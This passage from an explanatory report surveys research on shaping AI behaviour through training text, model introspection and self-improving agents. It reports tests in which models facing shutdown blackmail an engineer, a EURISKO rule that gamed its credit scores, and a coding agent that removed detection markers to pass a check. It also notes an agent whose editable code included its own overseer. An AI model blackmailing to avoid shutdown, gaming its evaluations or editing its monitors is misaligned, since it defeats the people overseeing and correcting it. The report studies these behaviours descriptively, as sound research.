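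OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may make alignment more salient, which helps the model learn good behaviour from later training. In that case, text about AI changed the weights and perhaps the behaviour, but didn't move the model towards the conduct the text described.

Anthropic got larger effects from different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated texts about the constitution (Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should think and behave) and on stories about AIs behaving admirably. In one test, a model controls a company's email and learns from the messages that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. This training cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the texts targeted blackmail. In separate runs, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted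 through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results.

These documents described one model by name and explained the reasons for its conduct, whereas the earlier stories were about various fictional AIs. This may be why the two companies got different results. But the companies also used different models, tests and later training, so comparing their results can't establish whether this is the reason.

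A description of an AI becomes self-knowledge only if the model applies it to itself, and models do this imperfectly. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario called the AI by a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution documents also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. Kutasov and colleagues found the same gap in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished commercial model.

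In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the problem by writing in the first person from the start. They inserted short reflections into about a tenth of the training documents, each commenting on the preceding text in the voice of an assistant that follows a set of written principles. Before each reflection, they placed the same marker that would later introduce the assistant's replies. They also used the same voice in post-training, and the benefits were smaller when they didn't.

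Timing made a large difference. One version of the model learned from the reflections throughout training, and another only near the end. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections, the early version chose the risky option less often than the late one, by about 4 points in a model of 1.7 billion weights and 19 points in one of 3 billion. The early version also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the late version and models trained without reflections preferred learning and creativity. Late training was enough for the model to resist prompts designed to make it break its rules.

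Tice and colleagues had found much less benefit from starting early. After post-training, their model trained with aligned stories throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model that got the stories only in a final stage, about 1% of its training. The two experiments used different texts and different tests, so it remains unclear whether first-person reflections need to start earlier than stories do.

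### Descriptions that affect later learning

Text about a model can also change what the model learns from other text. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using two specifications for Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model. Both described the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. They trained two copies of the model, each on documents about a different specification, and then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

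The first copy later preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese conversations fitted either explanation, and the earlier documents determined which one each copy generalised from.

Li, Wichers and colleagues then wrote a more serious specification about self-preservation, with arguments for why a model should accept being replaced. They tested it on two open Qwen models in scenarios like the blackmail one. Training on documents about the specification and then fine-tuning on example conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither step alone reduced the rates nearly as much. Fine-tuning with written-out reasoning, the strongest alternative they tried, left the rates at 48% and 14%.

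Of the experiments on training text, this one comes closest to falling between weak and strong self-modification, if the developers' training program counts as part of the system. The change is weak because the documents changed only the contents of the weights, but it affected what the model learned from later examples. The billing agent's note about failed assumptions might have a similar effect.

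When a language model takes in information about itself, it is hard to tell whether it has acquired a belief about itself or only learned to continue a familiar kind of story. The experiments in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) separate these possibilities. The model trains on roughly 4,600 documents for each of two opposing worlds. The documents describe what certain authorities reward but never show an AI acting on that information, so the model has no example to imitate. If its behaviour then follows the rewards, it must have inferred for itself how to act.

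A model can acquire false beliefs through training. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models absorb invented facts. They found that training documents work best when they agree with one another and state the claim directly. Realism and the apparent credibility of the source mattered much less. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the method sometimes fails, particularly with implausible claims. But a developer who generated enough consistent documents could probably get a model to insist that it had 80 layers, whatever the real number.

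### Training a model to report on itself

Models can sometimes describe things about themselves that were never stated in their training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles and then asked them to describe their attitude to risk. The models described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training examples contained only choices.

Plunkett (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, made the test numerical by fine-tuning GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to weigh the features of each option using randomly drawn weights. For example, a model might learn to choose flats by giving rent a weight of 0.7 and floor area a weight of 0.3. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models could report their weights fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Further training on such reports made them more accurate, and the improvement carried over to decisions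 that the models hadn't learned through fine-tuning.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what particular internal features represent, how parts of the computation affect one another, and which words in the input influenced an answer. They took the correct answers from tools that researchers already use to inspect networks. After tens of thousands of examples, a model usually explained itself better than a different model with the same training could explain it, even when the other model was more capable. Anthropic has similarly trained models, called Activation Oracles, to answer questions in ordinary language about activations, the numbers that pass through a network as it works.

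Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour does so better than another model trained to predict it. Song and colleagues replied that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, and a model is most similar to itself. Beyond this effect of similarity, they found no further advantage from a model predicting itself, so the advantage Binder and colleagues found needn't mean that the model monitors itself. In the same way, a person can often guess how her identical twin will react by imagining her own reaction, without access to the twin's mind.

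It is also unclear whether training for self-report changes only the reports, since the same parameters produce both the reports and the behaviour. Suppose the model that gives rent a weight of 0.7 in its choices at first reports 0.4. Training could make the report more accurate either by raising it to 0.7 or by lowering the weight in the model's choices towards 0.4. Examples with 0.7 as the right answer train the model to report 0.7, but they don't prevent its choices from changing. Researchers have to measure the choices again after the training to find out which happened.

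The explanations that Li, Guo and colleagues used for training describe the network as it was before that training. Learning them changes the weights, so they remain true of the trained model only if the features they describe survive the change. This is the fixed-point condition f(D) = D again. However, a small amount of fine-tuning may well leave most features nearly unchanged.

### Injected concepts

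A model may correctly say that it is a transformer without having examined anything, because it learned this from its training text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, uses this example to explain why an accurate self-report is not enough for introspection. The internal state being reported must also cause the report, and must do so inside the network, not through the model drawing conclusions from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must register the state as its own before putting it into words.

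In experiments first published in October 2025, Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested this by directly changing the internal states of Claude models. He found the pattern for a concept such as "bread" by recording a model's activations when someone asked about bread and subtracting its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its network, added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

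A trial counted as a success if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then identified the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and injection strength. The ordinary commercial models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some versions trained to avoid refusals gave many more false alarms.

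Detecting an injected thought is more interesting than naming it, because the network has to react to the presence of the added pattern to answer yes when asked about it. Naming it is less surprising, since adding the pattern for "bread" should make the network more likely to say "bread" anyway. Lindsey checked whether injections simply make a model say yes more often by asking unrelated questions to which the usual answer is no, and found no such effect. He also told the model it could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, in case it was claiming detections only to mention the word. It still detected 18% of injections.

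In most trials the model failed. It sometimes denied noticing anything while still mentioning the injected concept, as when it added, after an injection of "ocean", that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections produced garbled text. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers looked like introspection. Models may have invented the vivid details they added, such as a thought that felt "overly intense".

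In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually apologised and said it was an accident. If he had also injected the pattern for "bread" before the forced word, the model more often claimed the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the word had no comparable effect. The model was evidently using its earlier internal state, and not just the written conversation, to judge what it had intended.

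Models can also change these states when told to. While copying a sentence, Opus 4.1 represented aquariums more strongly when told to think about them than when told not to. The difference had faded by the network's last layer, so it did not affect the copied sentence. This is a kind of self-control, but it changes only the model's momentary state, not its weights.

### What the reports depend on

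*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeats the injection experiment on open models and examines the mechanisms that produce their answers. The experiment used 500 concepts and several versions of the question. With three versions, including one that understated how often injections occur, Gemma 3 (a 27-billion-weight model from Google) and a larger Qwen model detected some injections and raised no false alarms. The results were worse when the prompt didn't explain the experiment or described injections in suggestive terms. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, and separately Lederman and Mahowald, have also observed open models detecting injections.

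The ability depends on post-training. Before it, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 42% of trials without an injection and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. The developers of another model, OLMo, have released copies from each stage of its training. False alarms were common after OLMo learned to imitate good answers, and fell to almost zero only after it trained on pairs of better and worse answers.

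The study traced detection in Gemma to two groups of features. Features in later layers push the model towards answering no. Features in earlier layers respond to unusual activity and switch the later ones off, which lets the model answer yes. Different concepts trigger different early features, but these act on many of the same later ones.

A single direction that pushes the network towards "yes" accounts for a substantial part of the results, but not all of them. To test this, the researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the opposite one. If a single "yes" direction were responsible, at most one of the two injections could trigger a detection, but both did in 23.3% of the pairs.

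Gemma's reports also understated what the network could detect. Post-training often teaches models to deny having thoughts, and when the researchers removed the internal pattern associated with refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They also trained one fixed list of numbers to add to the network's activations. This raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts outside the training set, with no meaningful increase in false alarms. An addition this small is unlikely to have created a new detector, so the training seems mainly to have changed whether the model reports what its network already registers, at least for this task. A model's denial that it notices anything is therefore weak evidence about what is happening inside it.

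All these tests concern what a model is processing at one moment. A model that notices "bread" among its activations learns nothing about how many layers it has or how its attention works. Lindsey also notes that models can misdescribe how they carry out a calculation. The explanations in the work of Li, Guo and colleagues are closer to what a model would need to know to redesign itself, because they cover internal features and how these affect one another. But the models learned to give those explanations from answers that researchers had first obtained with external tools.

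## What do today's self-rewriting systems change, and what stays fixed?

Today's self-rewriting programs need very little self-knowledge of this kind. Most of them edit the ordinary code around a language model, test the result and keep the changes that score well. Both the method and its best-known failure predate language models.

### EURISKO and the rule that took credit

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built EURISKO in the early 1980s. The program worked with heuristics, which are rules of thumb such as "if an operation gives interesting results, try it on extreme cases". It stored each heuristic as a record with slots for when it applied, what it did and how much it was worth, with a score of up to about 1,000. It stored concepts in the same format, so one heuristic could work on another. For example, a heuristic for narrowing overly broad concepts could also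 narrow overly broad heuristics, including itself.

In 1981 Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of the space-battle game *Traveller*, and won. He won again the next year under changed rules. The program ran overnight, and in the mornings Lenat threw out its worse ideas. He credited himself with about 60% of the victory and the program with about 40%.

EURISKO also had to divide credit among its rules. One rule the program had created soon reached nearly the highest possible worth. Lenat couldn't at first see why, then found that it added its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable discovery. The rules had access to all of EURISKO's code and could have changed any safeguard he wrote there, so he eventually put a small part of the program out of their reach.

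Most of what is known about EURISKO comes from Lenat's own accounts. By those accounts, its self-modification was strong because the rules for inventing rules could themselves change. But the heuristics could also edit the records that determined their worth, so the evaluation criterion was exposed too. Lenat eventually put the scoring code where the system couldn't modify it, and nearly every later system does the same.

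### Editing the scaffold around a frozen model

Most present systems leave the language model alone and rewrite its scaffold. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) has a compact notation for this, in which an agent at generation t is

A_t = (θ, Σ_t)

Here θ again stands for the weights and Σ for the scaffold. Only Σ has a subscript, because θ is the same in every generation.

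*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) starts with an agent that can already write and run code. A program tests the agent on a set of problems and saves its code and scores in an archive. The program then has the agent with the best record so far read the archive, think of an improvement and build it into a new version. The program runs the same tests on the new version, and the cycle repeats.

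The first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Later versions wrote tools that change selected lines, and at the ninth iteration one added a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. Over 15 iterations, the share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The iterations cost about $7,000 in model fees.

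The score rose unevenly, reaching 47% at iteration 9 and falling to 27% at iteration 13 before peaking at iteration 14. With only 50 problems, chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by seven percentage points. The overall rise is much too large to be explained by chance, but the order of neighbouring versions is weak evidence of which is better.

Gains were also small where the model was already good, as on difficult mathematics and science questions. The agent mostly passed these to o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and the tools it added made little difference. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the additions interrupted the model's reasoning.

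"Best" here means the highest value of a formula that the researchers chose:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Costs above $10 count as $10, and a problem that runs out of time gets half the value. An agent that gave up on every problem immediately, at no cost, would score 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The published averages give the first agent about 0.59 and the last about 0.68, if the four tests are weighted equally and timeouts are ignored. Giving up would have scored nearly as well as the first agent. The rising test scores indicate that the run didn't move toward giving up, but a search with more steps or a weaker starting agent might have.

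The agent was also less clearly separated from the systems that evaluated it than in Lenat's work. The editable code included an overseer, a second model that checks about every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task, and can cancel its work. The codebase also contained the definitions of two of the four tests.

### An archive of ancestors

A search that always builds on the best agent can get stuck when every small change makes that agent worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dealt with this by breeding from weaker agents too. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a test:

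1. The program picks a parent from an archive, which at first contains one simple coding agent.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a problem it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child tries 10 coding problems and goes on to more of them if it does well.
5. If the child still runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

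An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of problems it solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 50% and has four children gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the program is almost three times as likely to choose it.

Two of the best final agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. Their descendants developed tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and began making several attempts at a problem and using a model to pick the best one.

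Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran 80 iterations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet making the edits, then removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. They tested the system on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
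| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the starting agent made every edit, so that the improver never changed, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points. The full system's score rose by 30 points. Strong self-modification therefore added about 11 points over a fixed improver with the same number of attempts. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a gap of 10 points is probably not due to chance if the other versions vary as little.

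One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Much of that was spent on failures, since only 51% of the child agents could still do basic code editing. The share was even lower, at 32.5%, when the starting agent made every edit.

The improvements carried over unevenly to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older model, the evolved scaffold solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, compared with 19% for the original. On Polyglot, an evolved scaffold raised the same model's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

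Perrier and Koch disagree about whether this program alters its own evaluative framework. Koch is right about the system as built. The archive, the rule for choosing parents and the tests all stay fixed, as do the weights and the diagnosis by o1. Only the code that solves problems and carries out edits changes. That makes the self-modification strong, but the program cannot change every part of the improver.

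An agent can still game a fixed criterion. The diagnosis step on SWE-bench gave o1 the hidden tests for the failed problem, which could have led it to propose code that fits those tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. In a side experiment, however, they asked the system to reduce cases in which a model claims to have used a tool without using it. One agent couldn't edit the checking function but got a perfect score by removing the markers the function needed to detect such claims.

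### Making the improver editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on its test problems and self-editing both being coding tasks, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. An agent that wrote poems could become a better poet without getting better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent solves the problems, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including its own code. There is no separate diagnosis. The meta agent starts with one instruction, to modify any part of the code, and can look at earlier agents, their scores and the number of rounds left.

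On Polyglot, the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score on the full set rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new system did much better on two tasks outside coding. One was predicting whether machine-learning conferences had accepted a paper, and the other was writing reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's movements while it learns.

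| Version | Paper decisions | Robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 71% | 0.372 |
| The starting meta agent makes every edit | 0% | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0% | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine adapted by hand to each task | 59% | 0.348 |

These are medians of five runs on problems the agents hadn't seen. The zeros for paper decisions make the gain look larger than it is, because the starting agent failed by not answering in the required format. Random guesses in that format would have scored about 50% if conferences had accepted half the papers. A reviewer program designed by people scored 63%. The difference between hyperagents and the version adapted by hand is not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the system replaced some human engineering.

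Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the meta agents had become better at improving task agents. They took hyperagents from the finished runs, froze their meta agents and had them edit task agents to do an unfamiliar job, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, the best task agents made by the evolved meta agents had a median accuracy of 63%, compared with zero for those made by the original meta agent.

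The improvement might have come from the evolved task agents, so the researchers also transferred each part separately. An evolved meta agent working on the original task agent reached 62%, while the original meta agent working on an evolved task agent reached only 10%. This is the most direct evidence in this section that self-modification made a meta agent better at improving task agents.

Most of the changes were bookkeeping. The meta agents had written code to record scores across generations and check whether they were rising. They had also built themselves a memory, which was strong self-modification. Adding an entry to that memory was only weak self-modification. In one entry, they noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

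Starting with evolved hyperagents seems mainly to have saved time. In a longer trial of 200 rounds, with the meta agents still able to change, systems that started with evolved hyperagents reached 64% and systems that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the toy model, this looks more like a higher starting value of C than a higher exponent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

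A hyperagent can edit its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way it calls the language model. The weights, test problems, scoring and number of rounds stay fixed. The rule for choosing parents also stays fixed, except in a preliminary experiment. The researchers kept these parts fixed partly to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. In Koch's scheme, the system's self-modification is structural but not evaluative.

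### Other parts to change

Several related systems change other parts of an agent or choose its parents differently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) includes Gödel Agent, which replaces its own functions while running, much as the Python example replaced an invoice's tax method. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how productive their whole line of descendants has been. Live-SWE-agent writes itself new tools during a job.

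Agents that start out better gain less from self-modification. According to figures collected in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), Live-SWE-agent improved from 70.6% to 75.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while agents that began at 20% or below gained 30 points or more. MemCoder, which changes only its memory and so counts as weak, improved from 68.4% to 77.8%. We can't rank the systems by these numbers because they use different models and sometimes different problems. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that strong self-modification always improves agents more than weak self-modification does.

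By the autumn of 2026, researchers were also changing θ and Σ together. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites HELIX (by Tianyu Fan and Chao Huang) and SIA, which both update the model along with its harness, another word for the scaffold.

Testing every new agent takes the most resources in all these loops. Because the scaffold is ordinary source code, someone can read an edit before running it, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* explores how far this can help. Reading an edit shows what it does to the program, but not whether the new agent will perform better.

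### A model that writes its own lessons

The weights are harder to edit than the scaffold, because a model can't read them as it reads code. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, avoided the problem by letting a model write the material for its own training. In their system, called SEAL, the model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it. An ordinary training program adjusts the weights on that list:

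θ′ ← SFT(θ, SE)

SE is the "self-edit", the text the model wrote, and SFT is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on given examples. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

A second, outer loop improves the self-edits. The model writes several for each passage, and the program tries each one on a separate copy of the model. The program then trains the model to write more like the one that helped most. This changes how the model prepares material to learn from, while the inner loop changes what it knows.

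Before any training on the passages, a model with seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passages alone raised this only to 33.5%. With its own lists of implications, the model reached 39.7%, and after two rounds of the outer loop it reached 47.0%. With lists written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, it reached 46.3%.

In a second experiment, a smaller model chose training settings as well as data. It worked on ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. The model chose how to make extra examples, such as by rotating or flipping the grids, and set the learning rate (η in the training rule given earlier) and the number of passes. After practice, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. But there were only eight test puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them with good settings,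 and it solved all eight with settings chosen by people.

Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the program has to train and test a model. A round of 50 passages with five self-edits each would take two to three hours if the program tried them one at a time. The model also got worse at questions about earlier passages as it learned new ones, which is the problem that continual learning tries to solve.

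A single lesson is weak self-modification, but getting better at writing lessons is closer to strong self-modification because it affects what the model will learn from passages it hasn't yet read. The model had never practised studying passages together, but when it studied 200 new ones this way, it reached 43.8%, compared with 41.0% for lessons written without practice.

But the researchers ran the outer loop and supplied the questions used to decide which lessons were good. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that changes the scaffold, but both projects restrict self-edits to data and settings for a fixed weight-update rule.

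### Faster training for the next model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can affect a model less directly. The user supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator that scores candidates. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes, the system then picks earlier programs from a database and has language models propose changes. It compiles and scores the results, and saves the best in the database. Mathematicians use the same loop to search for new constructions, and the user usually supplies the evaluator there too, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

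The candidates can be almost any code. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications to data-centre scheduling, circuit design and kernels (short routines for operations such as matrix multiplication). One of those kernels was used to train Gemini, the model family that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster and that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

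A routine that becomes 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so if total training time fell by 1%, the routine took up about a twentieth of it. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. Hines used the same arithmetic for a system with a slow part it can't modify.

The kernel performs the same computation as before in less time. Like the billing agent's move to a faster server, this speedup is neither weak nor strong self-modification. AlphaEvolve's search procedure and the weights of the model proposing the edits stay the same. A later Gemini can run inside AlphaEvolve, which creates a loop, but so far the known contribution to each cycle is small.

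### The laboratory as the system

AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building new ones, so a company and its models together form a system that modifies itself. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Work counts as led by Claude if it reaches the level Anthropic calls AL4, and people still supervise it.

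Both figures come from Anthropic, which says it used its own models to make the ratings for the second. Those ratings judged who led a project, so models from one developer both did the work and assigned credit for it. Nobody has shown that this inflated the number, but an outside rater would make it more convincing.

Neither figure measures the speed of research. Suppose writing code takes 40% of the time in a research project, and choosing questions, waiting for training runs and interpreting results take the rest. If coding became instantaneous, the project would still take 60% as long, so research would go about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to halve the total time projects take.

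That helps explain how Claude can write most of the code without a matching jump in progress. Anthropic said in a system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model, that it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

### Is a successor a modified self?

The title *When AI builds itself* implies that the AI is modifying itself, which is disputed. A model that helps to build its successor doesn't change its own weights. It reads and edits the training code, starts a run and studies the scores, as a human researcher would. If a rival company gave Claude its code, Claude could do much the same work on the rival's model. On one view, this process is automated engineering, and calling it self-modification suggests a kind of inner access that the models lack.

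Today's self-rewriting systems seem to have little understanding of their own internals. Zweiger and colleagues considered it infeasible to put a model's weights in its own context. The model that Fan and colleagues tested could inspect its weights, but the only fault it located was an artificial one. For a researcher model, its training code and test results are far better sources of information than anything it can find out about its own internals.

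However, if building a successor isn't self-modification, then the Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't modify itself either, because the parent stays unchanged in the archive and the improved code belongs to a child. The same is true of the other agents that write new versions of their own scaffolds. Supporters of the objection may not want to exclude these systems.

The child inherits nearly all of its parent's code, whereas a company may train a new model from random weights. A defender could point to this difference, but it is one of degree, because a new model may also inherit its predecessor's training program and architecture, with a few changes, and text that the predecessor wrote.

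Growth can accelerate if each model is better than the last at building the next one, whether or not the models count as the same system. Chalmers's argument about a series of AIs relies only on this improvement. Whether they are the same system matters more when asking if understanding one's own code changes self-modification. Successors are weak evidence on that question, because a model could build a better one while knowing no more about itself than about a competitor.

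As this report uses the term, a company that changes its training methods is engaging in strong self-modification, and AI companies were doing that long before their models could help. Claude, considered on its own, is not modifying itself when it works on a successor. Anthropic's figures describe how much of the company's self-modification Claude now carries out.

### The systems compared

The last column of the table classifies each system by the deepest change it makes to itself.

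| System | What it can read | What it can edit | What it can't edit | Who sets the evaluation criterion | Weak or strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics and code | Heuristics, concepts and, at first, the records of their worth | A small protected part, added later | Lenat, though a rule found a way to exploit it | Strong |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Its code, earlier agents and their scores | Its whole scaffold, including the overseer | The weights and the loop that picks the best agent | The researchers | Strong |
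| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its code and a proposal from a separate model | Its scaffold | The weights, diagnosis step, choice of parents and tests | The researchers | Strong, with part of the improver fixed |
| Hyperagents | Its code, earlier agents and their scores | Its scaffold, including the meta agent | The weights, tests and, in the main experiments, choice of parents | The researchers | Strong |
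| SEAL | A passage or a few examples | Its weights, by way of training data and settings | The update rule and the reward | The researchers | Weak for each lesson, closer to strong for practice at writing them |
| AlphaEvolve | Candidate programs and their scores | Those programs, including a kernel used to train Gemini | Its search procedure and its model's weights | The user | Neither |
| Anthropic with Claude | Training code and experimental results | Code and training methods for later models | The weights of the model doing the work | People at Anthropic | Strong for the company, neither for Claude alone |

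## Do AI systems need gradual local rewiring to keep pace with humans?

Most self-rewriting systems built so far don't change their language model's weights, while a person's brain keeps changing its connections all day. AI systems may not need this gradual rewiring to keep up with people, because the brain's way of learning partly makes up for limits that computers don't share. A brain can't store its past experiences exactly, return to last week's version of itself, or copy what another brain has learned.

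### How a brain rewires itself

The strength of a synapse depends on what has recently happened there. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that short bursts of electrical pulses strengthened synapses in the hippocampus of rabbits for hours. The simplest rule for such changes, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is

Δw = η x y

where w is the strength of the synapse, x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron and η is the speed of learning. The rule is local because x and y are both available at the synapse. Many synapses contain a molecular gate, the NMDA receptor, that lets calcium in only when the sending neuron has released its chemical signal and the receiving neuron is already active. The calcium then sets off the change in strength.

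A synapse typically gets stronger if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaker if the order is reversed. Many models of learning also multiply this change by a third factor, the level of a chemical such as dopamine, which reaches many synapses at once and may signal that something went better than expected. Even then, the rule for updating a synapse doesn't use the strength of any other synapse.

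Brains also make and remove connections. Many synapses sit on spines, small bumps on a neuron's branches that researchers can watch through a microscope in living mice. Two studies from 2002 found very different turnover rates. Joshua Trachtenberg and colleagues found that about half the spines in the part of the cortex that processes signals from the whiskers lasted at least a month, and the rest a few days or less. Jaime Grutzendler and colleagues found that 96% of spines in the visual cortex of adult mice lasted a month, compared with 73% in young mice. The teams studied different regions and ages and used different methods to see through the skull, so there is no single figure for the cortex. Spines in the hippocampus seem to be shorter-lived, and Alessio Attardo and colleagues estimated in 2015 that they last one to two weeks on average.

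These mice were living ordinary lives in cages, so much of the turnover may have little to do with learning. Mice that learned to reach for food provide better evidence. New spines appeared in their motor cortex within an hour of training, and further practice stabilised some of them.

Adult plasticity has limits. Experience can't give an adult a new type of neuron or a new long-distance bundle of nerve fibres, and most of the neurons in the adult cortex date from before birth. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed that closing one of a kitten's eyes for its first few months leaves most of the visual cortex unresponsive to that eye, while closing an adult cat's eye has little effect. Adults also recover much less well than children from losing half the brain. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Nested Learning* that children who lose half the brain to surgery for severe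 epilepsy can go on to lead largely normal lives.

Most adult learning is therefore weak self-modification. Recent activity can also make a synapse easier or harder to change, which makes the distinction between weak and strong self-modification slightly less clear, but this happens through inherited mechanisms that the adult can't replace.

### Why the cortex learns slowly

In 1953 a surgeon removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new events, although he kept most of his older ones. He still improved over several days at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, without remembering that he had tried it before.

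James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation in 1995 called complementary learning systems theory. The hippocampus stores single episodes quickly and keeps them separate. The cortex learns what many episodes have in common, and it has to learn slowly because it stores this knowledge in shared connections. The hippocampus later replays recent episodes, partly during sleep, so the cortex receives new episodes mixed in with old ones.

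One of their examples was a network that already knew about several birds and fish and then had to learn about penguins. A much smaller network shows the problem. It has two inputs, "bird" and "songbird", and its output says whether an animal can fly:

output = w₁ × bird + w₂ × songbird

After each example, the network adds 0.5 × (correct answer − output) × input to each weight. A robin is a bird and a songbird, so both inputs are 1, and the correct answer is 1. A penguin is only a bird, and its correct answer is 0. The network starts out having learned that birds fly, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.

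| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Output for robin | Output for penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four penguins in a row | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
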